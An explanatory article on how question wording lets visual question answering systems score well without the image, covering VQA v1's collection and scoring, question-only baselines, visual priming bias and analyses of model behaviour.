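# Bias in visual question answering datasets and the question-only shortcut that led to synthetic benchmarks

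## How can a system answer a question about an image it has not seen?

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a natural-language question about an image. A system receives a photograph and a question, such as "How many slices of pizza are there?", "What color are her eyes?" or "Does it appear to be rainy?", and returns a short answer, usually a single word. The task has practical uses, such as helping blind people find out what a picture shows. It also tests machine vision, because a questioner can ask about anything in the scene. Kafle and Kanan (2016), in *Visual Question Answering*, a review of the field's first years, suggest that it could form part of a Turing test for image understanding. Such a test only works if a good score requires the image. On the first large VQA dataset, a program given only the question scored about 50%, and the same kind of program given both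 the question and the photograph scored about seven points higher.

### The dataset and its scoring

That dataset, now usually called VQA v1, comes from *VQA* (Antol, Agrawal and colleagues, 2015). It contains 204,721 photographs from COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes, and 50,000 clip-art scenes of paper-doll people, animals and household objects. The clip-art lets researchers study reasoning without first solving object recognition in real images. Each image has three questions, for a total of 614,163 about photographs and 150,000 about clip-art. The earlier DAQUAR dataset had 1,449 images, all of indoor scenes. VQA v1 and its successor became standard benchmarks for the field, and in 2025 the competitions built on them, the VQA challenges, won the Mark Everingham Prize.

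Crowd workers wrote the questions while looking at the image. Antol and colleagues described to them a smart robot that could already recognise objects, scenes and facial expressions, and asked them to stump it with a question that any person could easily answer from the picture. They also told workers to avoid questions that could be answered without the picture. Ten other workers then answered each question in a brief phrase. About 38% of the questions on photographs had a yes/no answer and 12% had a number. The remaining half, labelled "other" in the results tables, includes questions about colours, objects, places and sports.

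People often disagree about the right word, so the score for an open-ended answer depends on how many of the ten gave it:

accuracy = min(number of people who gave that answer / 3, 1)

Suppose the question is about the colour of a shirt, and six people write "white", three "tan" and one "off-white". A system that answers "white" or "tan" gets full marks, and one that answers "off-white" gets a third. The official script instead averages this score over every set of nine people out of the ten, because a human answerer can only be compared with the nine others. For "tan", three of the ten sets leave out someone who wrote it and give 2/3, while the other seven give 1, so the average is 0.9. "Off-white" averages 0.3. Full marks therefore require at least four people to give the same answer. Before comparing answers, the script also puts them in lower case, drops articles and turns number words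 into digits, according to VQA's *Results Format Overview*.

The formula can give full marks to both "yes" and "no" on the same question. Kafle and Kanan give the example "Would you like to fly in that?", to which four people said yes and six said no. They found that more than three people gave each answer in over 13% of yes/no questions. A system that says "yes" to every yes/no question scores about 71% on those questions, although "yes" is the majority answer to only 58% of them. Scoring is strict for longer answers because the wording must match exactly, and people who could see the photograph scored 83.30% overall. A VQA v1 score is therefore not quite the percentage of questions answered correctly, and the practical ceiling is well below 100%.

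### The standard model of 2015

The three-part model that Antol and colleagues built for the dataset turns an open question into a choice from a fixed list of answers.

A convolutional network, a kind of neural network that detects visual patterns in successive layers, processes the image. The model uses VGGNet, an existing photograph classifier, and keeps its settings fixed. VGGNet's last hidden layer produces 4,096 numbers that summarise the whole picture. An LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent network, processes the question one word at a time, updating a running summary, and ends with 1,024 numbers. Another layer shrinks the image summary to the same length, and the model multiplies the two lists element by element. A classifier uses the result to assign a probability to each of the 1,000 most common answers in the training data, and the model outputs the most probable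 one. Those 1,000 answers account for about 83% of all answers in the training and validation data, so the model cannot get most of the rest right.

Training adjusts the question network and the classifier to make the correct answer more probable, but it checks only whether the answer is right, not whether the image contributed. If "yellow" is probably the correct answer to "What color is the banana?", the model reduces its error by learning to answer from the words, and using the image can reduce the error only a little further.

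A language prior is what a model can infer about the likely answer from the wording of a question, without the image. The obvious way to measure it is to train a question-only model, which has the same design with the image part removed. Any accuracy this model achieves comes from the text alone. For example, it can answer "yellow" when asked the color of a banana, but it cannot detect that the banana in the image is green.

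Relying on the prior is a shortcut, a way to get correct answers on a test without the ability the test is meant to measure. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network trained to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when the experimenters moved the shapes, because it had learned position rather than shape. The first test did not expose this because its images shared the arrangement of the training images. VQA v1 has the same weakness. Its training and test questions come from the same pool of workers, under the same instructions, so a habit of phrasing that helps a system answer correctly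 in training also helps it in the test.

### Scores without the image

The published paper reports a model with a one-layer LSTM. A later revision lists the authors in a different order, so it is cited here as Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), *VQA*. It adds a deeper model with two layers and rescaled image features. Both versions include a question-only counterpart of each model, and the revision also describes some much cruder strategies.

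One of these strategies answers each question with the most common answer for its question type in the training data. In VQA v1, a question type is a class of questions that open with the same few words, such as "How many" or "What color". Where one type extends another, the shorter one excludes the questions that belong to the longer, according to the notes to the VQA release. An even simpler strategy answers "yes" to everything.

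The machine scores below are for open-ended questions about photographs on test-dev, the part of the test set that VQA's organisers set aside for development. The human scores come from a different part, test-standard. All scores are percentages.

| Method | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 29.66 | 70.81 | 0.39 | 1.15 |
| Commonest answer per question type | 37.54 | 71.03 | 35.77 | 9.38 |
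| Image only | 28.13 | 64.01 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| Question only, one-layer LSTM | 48.76 | 78.20 | 35.68 | 26.59 |
| Question and image, one-layer LSTM | 53.74 | 78.94 | 35.24 | 36.42 |
| Question only, two-layer LSTM | 50.39 | 78.41 | 34.68 | 30.03 |
| Question and image, two-layer LSTM | 57.75 | 80.50 | 36.77 | 43.08 |
| People, question only | 40.81 | 67.60 | 25.77 | 21.22 |
| People, question and image | 83.30 | 95.77 | 83.39 | 72.67 |

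Picking at random from the 1,000 most common answers gives 0.12% accuracy. The image-only model does slightly worse than answering "yes" every time, because without the question it cannot tell whether the answer should be a colour, a count or a yes. Knowing the question's opening words improves accuracy considerably, almost entirely on questions outside the yes/no group. For example, a "How many" question calls for a number, and the most common number is 2.

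The question-only models score well above this, and doing so does not seem to require much understanding of language. Agrawal and colleagues also tried a question-only model that ignores word order and records only which common words occur, with some extra weight on the first three words of the question. It reached 48.09%, less than a point behind the one-layer LSTM. It also beat a method that used the image, which scored 42.70%. That method found the four most similar training questions, chose the one whose picture looked most like the new picture, and copied its answer.

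These figures are from 2015 and 2016, for now-obsolete systems, but the fault recurs in current benchmarks. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that four frontier models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy on six widely used tests when they received no images.

Researchers had tested models without the image before VQA v1. *Exploring Models and Data for Image Question Answering* (2015) included "blind" models and a baseline that guessed the most common answer for each question type, using DAQUAR and a set of questions generated from COCO captions. Kafle and Kanan list a question-only model at 39.66% on a reduced version of DAQUAR, ahead of several earlier systems that used both question and image. VQA v1 was larger, which made it harder to blame such results on a small or peculiar dataset.

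### People who answered blind

Antol and colleagues also put each question to three people who could not see the picture and had to rely on common sense. When asked how many pickles were on a plate, all three correctly said one. When asked the colour of a hydrant, two said red and one said yellow, but it was white and orange. When asked what was on a bookshelf, they said books, but the shelf was empty. Answers given without the picture scored 40.81% overall, but only about 21% on the "other" questions. Antol and colleagues took this as reassurance that visual information is critical to the task and that common sense alone is not enough.

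That seems fair as a statement about people, but it is little guide to what a trained program can extract from the wording. The two-layer question-only model scored nearly ten points higher than people who answered without seeing the image. Those people relied on general knowledge of the world, while the model had 369,861 of the dataset's own questions with their answers. From these it could learn how often a given phrasing goes with "yes", which colours crowd workers tend to name, and which of several equivalent words they prefer. Knowing the preferred word doesn't require seeing the image or understanding the question, but it raises the score under exact matching. *Ask Your Neurons* (2016) reports a similar result on DAQUAR, where a version of its system without visual input beat people who answered without the image.

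So a low human score without the image does not prove that a benchmark needs the image, though it is still useful. Many later benchmarks lack even a human score with the image. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 101 reports on VQA benchmarks and found that 52 gave no such score.

### What the gap between 50.39% and 57.75% means

Adding the photograph to the two-layer model raised its accuracy by 7.36 points, to 57.75%. The gain was about five points for the one-layer model in the published paper. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, reran the two-layer pair on the validation questions and got 48.21% without the image and 54.40% with it, a gain of about six points, so the result does not depend on one portion of the data. This design can reach most of its accuracy from text alone, and anyone who saw only the 57.75% would badly overestimate how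 much the system relied on vision.

The photographs still matter a good deal in VQA v1. People scored more than 40 points higher when they could see the picture, and a system that matched their score with the picture would be about 33 points above the question-only model's 50.39%.

The gap was small in large part because the model's vision was weak. The model worked from a single summary of the whole scene, which is enough to recognise a tennis match but of little use for counting chairs. Agrawal and colleagues' breakdown by question type, given for the version that ignores word order, fits this explanation. Adding the image raised accuracy from 37.96% to 81.12% on "What sport" questions and from 23.12% to 59.70% on "What animal" questions. It lowered accuracy from 43.78% to 40.33% on "How many" questions and from 70.76% to 69.87% on "Is the" questions. The sport and animal questions together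 make up little more than 1% of the dataset and the other two types about a fifth, so the average gain is small. A one-sentence caption written by a person apparently helped the model at least as much as VGGNet's summary of the image. Accuracy was 54.70% with the caption in place of the image and 52.64% with the image features, though the two were measured on different parts of the data.

Better systems widened the gap on the same dataset. By late 2016, the strongest entry in Kafle and Kanan's review, a combination of several models with extra training data, had reached 66.5%, about 17 points above their question-only figure of 49.56%.

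Subtracting the question-only model's accuracy from the full model's also doesn't show how the full model reached any particular answer, because the two models were trained separately and their scores are averages. When both answer that the trees are green, the full model may have used the green pixels or only the words of the question. A system that scores 57.75% could be using the image for nearly every question and happening to agree with the question-only model on the easy ones, or it could be guessing from the text for almost all of them and using the image for the few that remain.

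Kafle and Kanan tested the 66.5% system by asking it, in three wordings, whether there were any people in a photograph. The answer was yes for half the pictures and no for the other half. The system scored 47% on this test, compared with 83% on the yes/no questions in VQA v1. Kafle and Kanan attributed the drop to severe bias in the training data, which is plausible but perhaps not the whole explanation, since always giving the same answer would have scored 50%. Although the system had scored 17 points above the question-only score, it could not reliably tell whether there was a person in the picture.

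## Why does the wording of a question give away its answer?

The question "What color are the trees?" occurs 73 times in VQA v1, and Kafle and Kanan found that "green" is the majority answer in 70 of those cases. Such regularities have three main sources: the world the pictures show, the people who wrote the questions, and the tools and materials used to collect the data. Regularities that come from the world still hold outside the dataset, but the other two kinds may not.

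### World, questioner and materials

Trees are usually green no matter who writes the questions, so anyone who knows this can guess the answer without having studied a dataset. *GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019), which introduces a later dataset of machine-generated questions about photographs, gives the similar examples that most tomatoes are red and most tables are wooden.

Some of the other regularities in VQA v1 are harder to guess from general knowledge. Goyal and colleagues report that "tennis" is the correct answer to 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that begin "How many". The tennis figure presumably reflects which photographs went into COCO. The figure for "2" probably has two causes. Many things come in pairs, and people also tend to ask for a count when a picture shows more than one of something but not too many to count.

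The workers wrote their questions while looking at the picture, and what they saw influenced what they asked. Goyal and colleagues call this the visual priming bias. People ask "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" about pictures that contain a clock tower, so the question itself is evidence for "yes". Questions that begin "Is there a clock" have the answer "yes" 98% of the time. A program that answers "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a", without reading further, scores 87% on those questions. Answering "yes" to all yes/no questions scores about 71%.

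Workers were told to avoid questions that could be answered without the picture, but this instruction could not stop the wording from giving away the answer. A question about a clock tower seems to require the image, and the worker who writes it cannot know that such questions nearly always have the same answer across thousands of pictures.

Priming can also favour "no". Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015), in *Yin and Yang*, studied the yes/no questions about VQA v1's clip-art scenes and found that answering "no" scores 98.18% on questions that begin "are there leaves on". They attribute this to people asking about a tree's leaves when it has none, but not thinking to ask when it is in full leaf. Only 22 questions begin this way, so the figure is better treated as an example than as a reliable measure of the effect.

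*Visual Dialog* (2016) describes a dataset in which one worker asked questions about a COCO photograph that only a second worker could see. The questioner had only a one-line caption to go on. "Yes" made up 46.96% of the yes/no answers, compared with 61.40% in VQA v1 by the same paper's count. That fits the priming explanation, but the workers' goals also differed, since these questioners were trying to imagine a scene through a conversation and the VQA v1 workers were trying to stump a robot.

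The tools used to collect the data also add regularities. Zhang and colleagues point out that the clip-art library contains no rain and no open doors. The answer to "Is it raining?" and "Is the door open?" is therefore always "no", and the answer to "Is it daytime?" is always "yes", so a model can learn these answers without using the image.

Agrawal and colleagues report scores by question type for people who answered blind and for the question-only model that ignores word order. Comparing the two helps to separate knowledge of the world from patterns in the dataset. On "what color" questions the people scored 28.71% and the model 33.37%, which suggests that the model answers these questions largely from common knowledge. The gap is much wider on "what sport" questions (17.86% and 37.96%) and "is there" questions (72.48% and 86.50%), where the model could learn from the training data that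 tennis is a common answer and that priming makes "yes" the usual one.

This comparison is rough, because some of the gap may come from people guessing less efficiently. Someone who knows that "yes" is correct 60% of the time scores 60% by always saying "yes", but only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% by saying "yes" to a random 60% of the questions.

### What the first four words reveal

Zhang and colleagues used a simple program to measure how much the opening of a question reveals about its answer. During training, the program stores the most common answer for each sequence of four opening words. Given a new question, it returns the answer stored for the first four words, or "yes" if that sequence did not appear in training.

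On 12,321 yes/no questions about clip-art scenes, this program scored 75.11%, compared with 68.67% for always answering "yes". The most frequent opening, "is the little girl", occurs 135 times. Answering "yes" to those questions scores 82.59%, even though the opening doesn't include what the girl is supposed to be doing. On the 61 questions that begin "is there a fire", answering "yes" scores 97.21%.

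A question-only neural network that processes the whole sentence reached 78.90%. The wording thus raises the network's score on these questions by about ten points, and a table of four-word openings is enough to gain more than six of them.

### Why equal numbers of "yes" and "no" are not enough

Goyal and colleagues explain that evening out the answers, for example by discarding questions until "yes" and "no" are equally common, would not remove the shortcut. This makes P(A), the overall distribution of answers, uniform. But a model can still use P(A|Q), the distribution of answers given the question, which can be very uneven even when P(A) is uniform.

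The following test has three questions, each asked about many pictures. All of its numbers are invented.

| Question | Share of the test | "Yes" correct | "No" correct | Points from the best fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a clock tower? | 30% | 90% | 10% | 27 |
| Are there leaves on the tree? | 30% | 10% | 90% | 27 |
| Is the man wearing a hat? | 40% | 50% | 50% | 20 |

Over the whole test, "yes" is correct for 27 + 3 + 20 = 50% of the questions, so a program that ignores the question scores 50% whichever answer it gives. A program that reads the question can answer "yes" for the clock tower and "no" for the leaves, and it scores 27 + 27 + 20 = 74% without seeing any pictures. Hudson and Manning call this unevenness question-conditional bias. Balancing the answers within each row removes it from the example and lowers the best score without pictures to 50%.

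### The best possible score without the image

The same reasoning gives a general limit. Suppose that each question has one correct answer and that the score is the percentage of exact matches. A question-only model has no basis for changing its answer to a question q from one picture to the next. Call its answer f(q). It is correct in a fraction P(f(q)|q) of the cases where q comes up, and its accuracy over the whole test is

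accuracy = Σ_q P(q) × P(f(q)|q)

Each term in the sum is largest when f(q) is the commonest answer to that question. The best accuracy open to any question-only model is therefore

best accuracy = Σ_q P(q) × max_a P(a|q)

Choosing answers at random does not beat this limit, because the expected score on each question is then a weighted average of the values P(a|q), which cannot exceed the largest of them. The same argument holds under VQA v1's partial-credit scoring if P(a|q) is replaced by the average credit for answer a.

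A model that uses only part of the question can be no more accurate than the best model that uses all of it. If a program could not tell the clock-tower question from the leaves question, it would have to give both the same answer, and would score 50% on them instead of 90%. A model that reads four words can therefore do better than one that reads none, and reading the whole question can improve accuracy further.

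The limit is hard to calculate for a real dataset because a freely typed question may occur only once, which automatically makes its one recorded answer the most common. Including such questions in the formula would push the result towards 100%, even if the wording revealed nothing about the answer. Researchers instead use the scores of trained question-only models, such as 50.39% on VQA v1, as minimum estimates, since a better model might extract more from the text.

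Conditional entropy, written H(A|Q), is a companion measure. It is the average uncertainty about the answer that remains once the question is known:

H(A|Q) = −Σ_q P(q) Σ_a P(a|q) log₂ P(a|q)

The result, measured in bits, is zero if every question determines its answer and log₂ k if k answers are equally likely for every question. In the invented test, the uncertainty is 1 bit before reading the question. Afterwards it is about 0.47 bits for the clock tower and leaves questions and 1 bit for the hat question. The average is 0.68 bits, so the wording removes 0.32 bits of uncertainty.

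The entropy of a dataset's answers can change while the best accuracy stays the same. Suppose half the cars in a dataset are white and the other half black. Always answering "white" scores 50%, and the entropy is 1 bit. If the other half are instead divided equally among five colours, the entropy rises to 2.16 bits, but "white" still scores 50%. Adding variety among the rarer answers can therefore raise a dataset's entropy without making it harder for a question-only model.

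Entropy can also be higher just because a question has more possible answers. Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020), in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, correct for this by dividing the entropy of each group of questions by the logarithm of its number of possible answers, so a score of 1 means the answers are perfectly even. The six car colours score 0.84. They applied the measure to GQA, grouping questions by kind and by the thing they ask about, such as the colour of a rose. Hudson and Manning had already made GQA's answers more even, but 51,045 of the 132,062 validation questions were still in groups that scored below 0.9.

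### Is a prior a fault?

A system that answers questions for real users should know that bananas are usually yellow. Suppose (with invented numbers again) that 95% of the bananas people ask about are yellow and 5% are green. In a dim photograph, a green banana may be three times as likely as a yellow one to produce the pixels. The odds of green are then 15 to 95, so "yellow" is still the better answer. In a clear photograph the ratio might be 100, and the odds of green are then 500 to 95. An ideal system uses the prior in both cases, and the image overrides it when the evidence is strong enough.

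Hudson and Manning call an educated guess "a legitimate choice" when other information is missing. They suggest that a test may be unfair if its makers deliberately give it different answer frequencies from the training data, because it penalises models for learning real properties of that data. Kervadec and colleagues also object to such artificial shifts, arguing that they do not reflect real-world tendencies and lead researchers to design models for one particular shift.

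That defence is strongest for regularities of the world and much weaker for visual priming. A blind person who asks whether there is a clock tower has not seen one, so the question no longer suggests that the answer is "yes". A model that learned this habit from VQA v1 would still favour "yes" and be misled. Knowing that a clip-art library contains no rain is also useless for images from anywhere else.

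Even a true regularity is a problem in a test of seeing, because the score does not distinguish recall from looking. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a peacock's legs. "Two" is correct for an ordinary peacock whether or not the model counts, so only a picture edited to show three legs can distinguish counting from recall.

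Current vision-language models, general models that accept images and text, can be much less accurate when the right answer is not the usual one. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 of them on pairs of pictures, such as a normal rabbit and a rabbit with four ears. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In 77% of their errors on the altered pictures, the models gave the usual count, such as two ears for a rabbit. A test with only the normal pictures would have made the models seem to count nearly as well as people.

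The models apparently recognise the subject in the picture and recall its usual count, rather than relying on the question's wording. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the subject's name with a general term, such as "animal" for "parrot", accuracy hardly changed. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, also found a visual trigger, since removing the background from their pictures raised counting accuracy by 21 points. Making P(A|Q) uniform prevents a model from guessing the answer from the text alone, but it can still guess from the text together with an object it recognises.

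A model that falls back on the usual answer may still be able to see the unusual one. Wang and colleagues put 16 solved examples in the prompt, mixing ordinary and altered pictures where possible, and did no further training. The accuracy of the largest Qwen3-VL model (235 billion parameters) rose by 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones. At least some of its errors therefore came from giving the prior too much weight on pictures it could read.

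## What did Agrawal, Batra and Parikh find about how models use the question?

A model's score does not show how much it relies on the picture. To investigate this, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, changed the inputs to trained models and recorded how their answers changed. Accuracy alone had also become a poor way to compare designs, because most methods scored between 60% and 70%, and only five points separated the nine best entries in the 2016 VQA Challenge.

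### The three models

Agrawal and colleagues trained three models on VQA v1's training questions and tested them on its validation questions.

CNN+LSTM is the two-layer model of 2015. The co-attention model led the VQA leaderboard in early June 2016. It gives more weight to the regions of the picture that seem relevant to the question, and it weights the parts of the question in a similar way. MCB (multimodal compact bilinear pooling) won the 2016 challenge on photographs. It also weights regions, but it combines picture and question more thoroughly than CNN+LSTM, which multiplies each number in the picture summary only by the number in the same position in the question summary. MCB approximates the result of multiplying every number in one summary by every number in the other.

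| Measure | CNN+LSTM | Co-attention | MCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy | 54.13% | 57.02% | 60.36% |
| Correlation of accuracy with distance from training examples | −0.41 | −0.42 | −0.14 (not significant) |
| Correlation of accuracy with unfamiliarity of the correct answer | −0.62 | −0.62 | −0.47 |
| Answers already final after half the question | 40% | 49% | 45% |
| Accuracy after half the question, as a share of full accuracy | 68% | 74% | 67% |
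| Repeated questions with one answer for at least half the images | 56% | 42% | 40% |

Agrawal and colleagues sum up these results by calling the models "myopic" and "stubborn" and saying they "jump to conclusions". They say they chose these words to make the findings easy to convey and do not claim the models are like people.

### Unfamiliar pictures and unfamiliar answers

Just before its final classifier, each model represents a question and its picture as a single list of numbers. Agrawal and colleagues measured the novelty of each validation example by the average distance from its list to the nearest lists from the training examples. Accuracy tended to fall as this distance grew. For example, CNN+LSTM failed to answer "wedding" to "What type of reception is being attended?" The nearest training questions asked about exercise equipment and desserts, and they were nearly twice as far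 away as the nearest neighbours of questions the model got right.

The correlation was much weaker for MCB, and Agrawal and colleagues suggest that MCB copes better with new combinations of question and picture. But they measured distance within each model's own representation, so the weak correlation could also mean that distance in MCB's representation is a poor guide to novelty. For each model, they reported the correlation at the number of neighbours that made it strongest (50, 15 and 1), which tends to overstate the relationship.

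They propose that a model could use the distance to predict its own failures and decline to answer. The distance identified 67.5% of CNN+LSTM's mistakes, 66.7% of the co-attention model's and 55.08% of MCB's. These percentages are hard to judge without the number of false alarms, since a rule that flagged every question would catch every mistake.

An unfamiliar answer reduced accuracy more than an unfamiliar question and picture did. Agrawal and colleagues used word vectors, which place words with similar uses close together, to measure how far the correct answer was in meaning from the answers to the nearest training examples. In all three models, accuracy fell more steadily with this distance than with the unfamiliarity of the question and picture. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the models tend to repeat answers from training.

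Their clearest example is a photograph of green safety cones. CNN+LSTM had been trained on almost the same question about orange cones, and it failed to answer "green". Its training data included cones and green things, but it could not combine the two, an ability Agrawal and colleagues call compositionality. In another case, CNN+LSTM answered "black and white" when asked the breed of a horse, which was a Clydesdale. The five nearest training questions also asked for a breed or kind of horse, and the recorded answer to all five was "brown". The model had apparently learned from careless answers that a question about a horse's breed calls for a colour.

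In *C-VQA*, Agrawal, Kembhavi and colleagues (2017) built a larger test around the green-cone problem. They redivided VQA v1 so that no question-answer pair in the test appeared in training, even with slightly different wording, although nearly all the individual words did. In the original division, 32.49% of the question-answer pairs in the validation set also appear in the training set. On the new division, accuracy fell by 7.5 points for CNN+LSTM, 7.0 for the co-attention model and 6.8 for MCB. The co-attention model's accuracy on questions that begin "what room is" fell by 32.56 points. In training, the correct answers to these questions included "kitchen" and "bedroom" but never "living room", which was one of the correct answers in the test.

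### Answers that settle halfway through the question

Agrawal and colleagues tested how much of the question the models use by giving them the picture with only the beginning of the question, then adding words from left to right. When the models had half the question, between 40% and 49% of their answers already matched their answers to the full question.

A model can settle on an answer and still be wrong. With half the question, CNN+LSTM scored about 37%, the co-attention model about 42% and MCB about 40%. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) reports that giving the most common training answer for each question type scores 35.13% on the validation questions. CNN+LSTM, with the picture and half the question, therefore did little better than a method that uses only the question's opening words. The comparison is a little unfair to CNN+LSTM, which had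 trained only on complete questions.

The appendix follows CNN+LSTM word by word through several questions:

- **"What type of surface is the man standing on?"** The model answered "umbrellas" after the first word, then "shadow", then "kite". It switched to "grass" as soon as it received "surface" and kept that answer, which was correct.
- **"How many different directions are the benches facing?"** The answer was "2" from "How many" onwards. The listed correct answer was 3, although "2" still earned 90% of the marks because some of the human answerers had given it.
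- **"Where is the light fixture in the photo?"** After "Where is the", the model gave the correct answer, "bathroom". It changed its answer as more words arrived and finished with "window".

Answering early is not always a fault. In the question about the man, once a model has the word "surface" and a picture of a man on grass, the rest of the question adds little. People who saw the picture and half the question might often settle on an answer early too, but Agrawal and colleagues did not test this. They infer that CNN+LSTM relies more on the first few words than on the last ones, but they did not try the second half of the question by itself, so the experiment shows only that the first half is often enough.

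In a related test, they removed one part of speech at a time from the questions. Removing question words such as "what" and "how" changed the most answers, and removing pronouns changed the fewest.

In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) estimated how much each word in a question contributed to the answers of another VQA v1 model, which had a validation accuracy of 61.1%. The six words that most often ranked first were "color", "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how". They suspect that the network uses such words to determine the type of answer, then chooses among the few answers of that type that it can produce for the picture. Most of these words come early in a question, which would explain why answers settle early. "Color" often comes in the middle, so position may matter less than the kind of word.

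The same model's answer often didn't depend on the subject of the question. Mudrakarta and colleagues took questions the model had answered correctly and replaced the subject with an unrelated noun, such as "copyrights" or "mornings". The answer stayed the same in 75.6% of cases. Adding "in not a lot of words" to the start of every question, which does not change the meaning, cut accuracy from 61.1% to 35.5%. Adding "answer this", which contains none of the influential words, cut accuracy only to 55.7%.

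Kafle and Kanan showed how much wording matters by asking an ensemble of MCB models to identify the sport in the same 5,237 photographs with three different questions. The ensemble scored 33.6% on "What are they doing?", 78% on "What are they playing?" and 86.4% on "What sport are they playing?". Some of the gap between the first two scores may be reasonable, since "doing" allows answers that do not name a sport. The gap between 78% and 86.4% is harder to justify, because "playing" already makes the meaning fairly clear in a picture of a sport.

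### One answer for many pictures

If a model uses the picture, its answer to a question should change when a new picture makes a different answer correct. Agrawal and colleagues found 263 questions that each appeared with at least 25 validation images. For each question, they calculated how often each model gave the same answer across the images. CNN+LSTM gave the same answer for at least half the images on 56% of the questions. The figure was 42% for the co-attention model and 40% for MCB. Agrawal and colleagues see the lower figures as a promising sign for models that weight regions of the picture.

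The 56% figure is less bad than it sounds. A model that answers a question only with "yes" or "no" must give one of those answers to at least half the images, so every yes/no question counts, even for a perfect model. The difference between CNN+LSTM and the other two must therefore come almost entirely from questions with more than two possible answers. A model should also repeat an answer when the correct answer rarely changes across images, so it is impossible to tell how much of the repetition is a fault without knowing how often the correct answers repeat.

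Models that repeated an answer across images were often still accurate. Agrawal and colleagues looked at questions for which a model gave the same answer for 50% to 55% of the images. Accuracy on these questions was 56% for CNN+LSTM, 60% for the co-attention model and 73% for MCB, each above the model's average for the whole validation set.

This is because the correct answers also repeat. Because of visual priming, people asked "What covers the ground?" only when snow covered it, so CNN+LSTM could answer "snow" every time and always be right. Repeating an answer can also raise accuracy on questions whose correct answers vary more, as long as the most common answer is correct more often than the model is on average.

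One weakness of the comparison with the average is that a question that appears with 25 or more pictures is probably short and general, and may be easier than a typical one. The accuracy figures also cover only a narrow range of repetition. They show that repeating an answer can accompany a good score, but not that it usually raises the score.

### Removing the picture or the question

The appendix more directly compares how much the question and the picture influence the answers of CNN+LSTM and the co-attention model. Agrawal and colleagues removed the picture by replacing its features with the average for all pictures, and they removed the question in the same way. They then restored the missing input and counted how many answers changed. Restoring the question changed about 40% more answers than restoring the picture, though it is not clear whether this is a ratio or a difference in percentage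 points. They conclude that the models are "heavily driven by question rather than the image".

Some of this difference would appear in any competent system. A system given only a picture cannot tell what kind of answer to give, so it has to change nearly every answer when it receives the question. If it is given only a question about the colour of the sky, it can guess "blue" and will often be right to keep that answer after seeing the picture. The direction of the result is therefore unsurprising, and it is more informative to measure how much the picture adds once the question is known.

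How much the picture helped the model depended heavily on the kind of question. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* reports that adding the picture to the question-only version of CNN+LSTM raised validation accuracy by only 0.8 points on yes/no questions and 0.2 on number questions, but by 11.7 on the others.

Mudrakarta and colleagues reached a different conclusion from a similar experiment. Their model kept 44.3% of its accuracy when given the picture and an empty question, and they took this to show that it relies largely on the image. CNN+LSTM also kept about 44% of its accuracy with the picture alone. Neither figure is good evidence that the models use the image, because their absolute scores were only about 27% and 24%, below the 29.66% that answering "yes" to everything scores on VQA v1's test-dev questions.

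The appendix also repeats the main tests on separate groups of questions:

- **Yes/no questions.** The co-attention model settled on an answer after only the first few words, and its accuracy at that point was already as high as with the whole question. CNN+LSTM needed at least 35% of the question. Both models were most sensitive to the removal of adjectives, perhaps because these questions often ask about a property, as in "Is the cup empty?". The co-attention model repeated its answers across pictures more than CNN+LSTM did.
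- **Number questions.** The two models settled at a similar rate. CNN+LSTM was most sensitive to adjectives and the co-attention model to question words. Here the co-attention model repeated itself less than CNN+LSTM.
- **Other questions.** The models again settled at a similar rate, and removing nouns affected both of them most.

Attention to picture regions therefore did not make the co-attention model less repetitive on every kind of question. The importance of nouns in the last group shows that the models' answers depended on more than the opening words of the question.

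### Why training produces this behaviour

Agrawal and colleagues point out that the behaviour is in some sense "correct" for these models and this dataset. Training minimises

loss = −Σ log p(correct answer | image, question)

over the training examples. If a model's picture summary does not help it to count zebras, the loss is lowest when the probabilities match how often each number is correct for that question in training, and the model then gives the commonest number for every picture.

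This explains the shortcut without assuming anything went wrong in training. Agrawal and colleagues ask whether fixing it will take new kinds of model or datasets with different biases.

### How later papers describe the findings

*From Visual to Acoustic Question Answering* (Abdelnour, Salvi and Rouat, 2019), which adapts the task to questions about sounds, summarises the 2016 paper as showing that "the type of questions has a huge impact on the results" of neural networks. Other papers that cite the 2016 paper in passing describe it similarly, but this is not its main claim.

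Some of the findings do support the summary. Models behave differently on yes/no, number and other questions, and removing question words shows that the words marking the type of question have a strong influence. The scores by group in *C-VQA* support the summary more directly. On the original validation questions, all three models scored between 79% and 82% on yes/no questions and between 33% and 35% on number questions, a far larger gap than the one between the best and worst model. But yes/no questions are also much easier to guess, so these scores do not show that the models understand them better.

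Agrawal, Batra and Parikh claim that the models depend more on the question than on the picture, often reach an answer before processing the whole question, and fail when the correct answer differs from those in the training data. A model could do all of this even if every question were of the same type.

Describing Agrawal and colleagues' paper in *CLEAR*, Abdelnour, Salvi and Rouat (2018) wrote that the way questions "are created" has a huge impact on what information a network uses. This is closer to the explanation of the snow example, where the questioner's view of the picture gave the answer away. However, it is an inference from their results, because Agrawal and colleagues did not compare ways of creating questions. When Abdelnour, Rouat and Salvi (2021) described the paper again in *NAAQA*, they returned to the type of question and softened "huge" to "strong".

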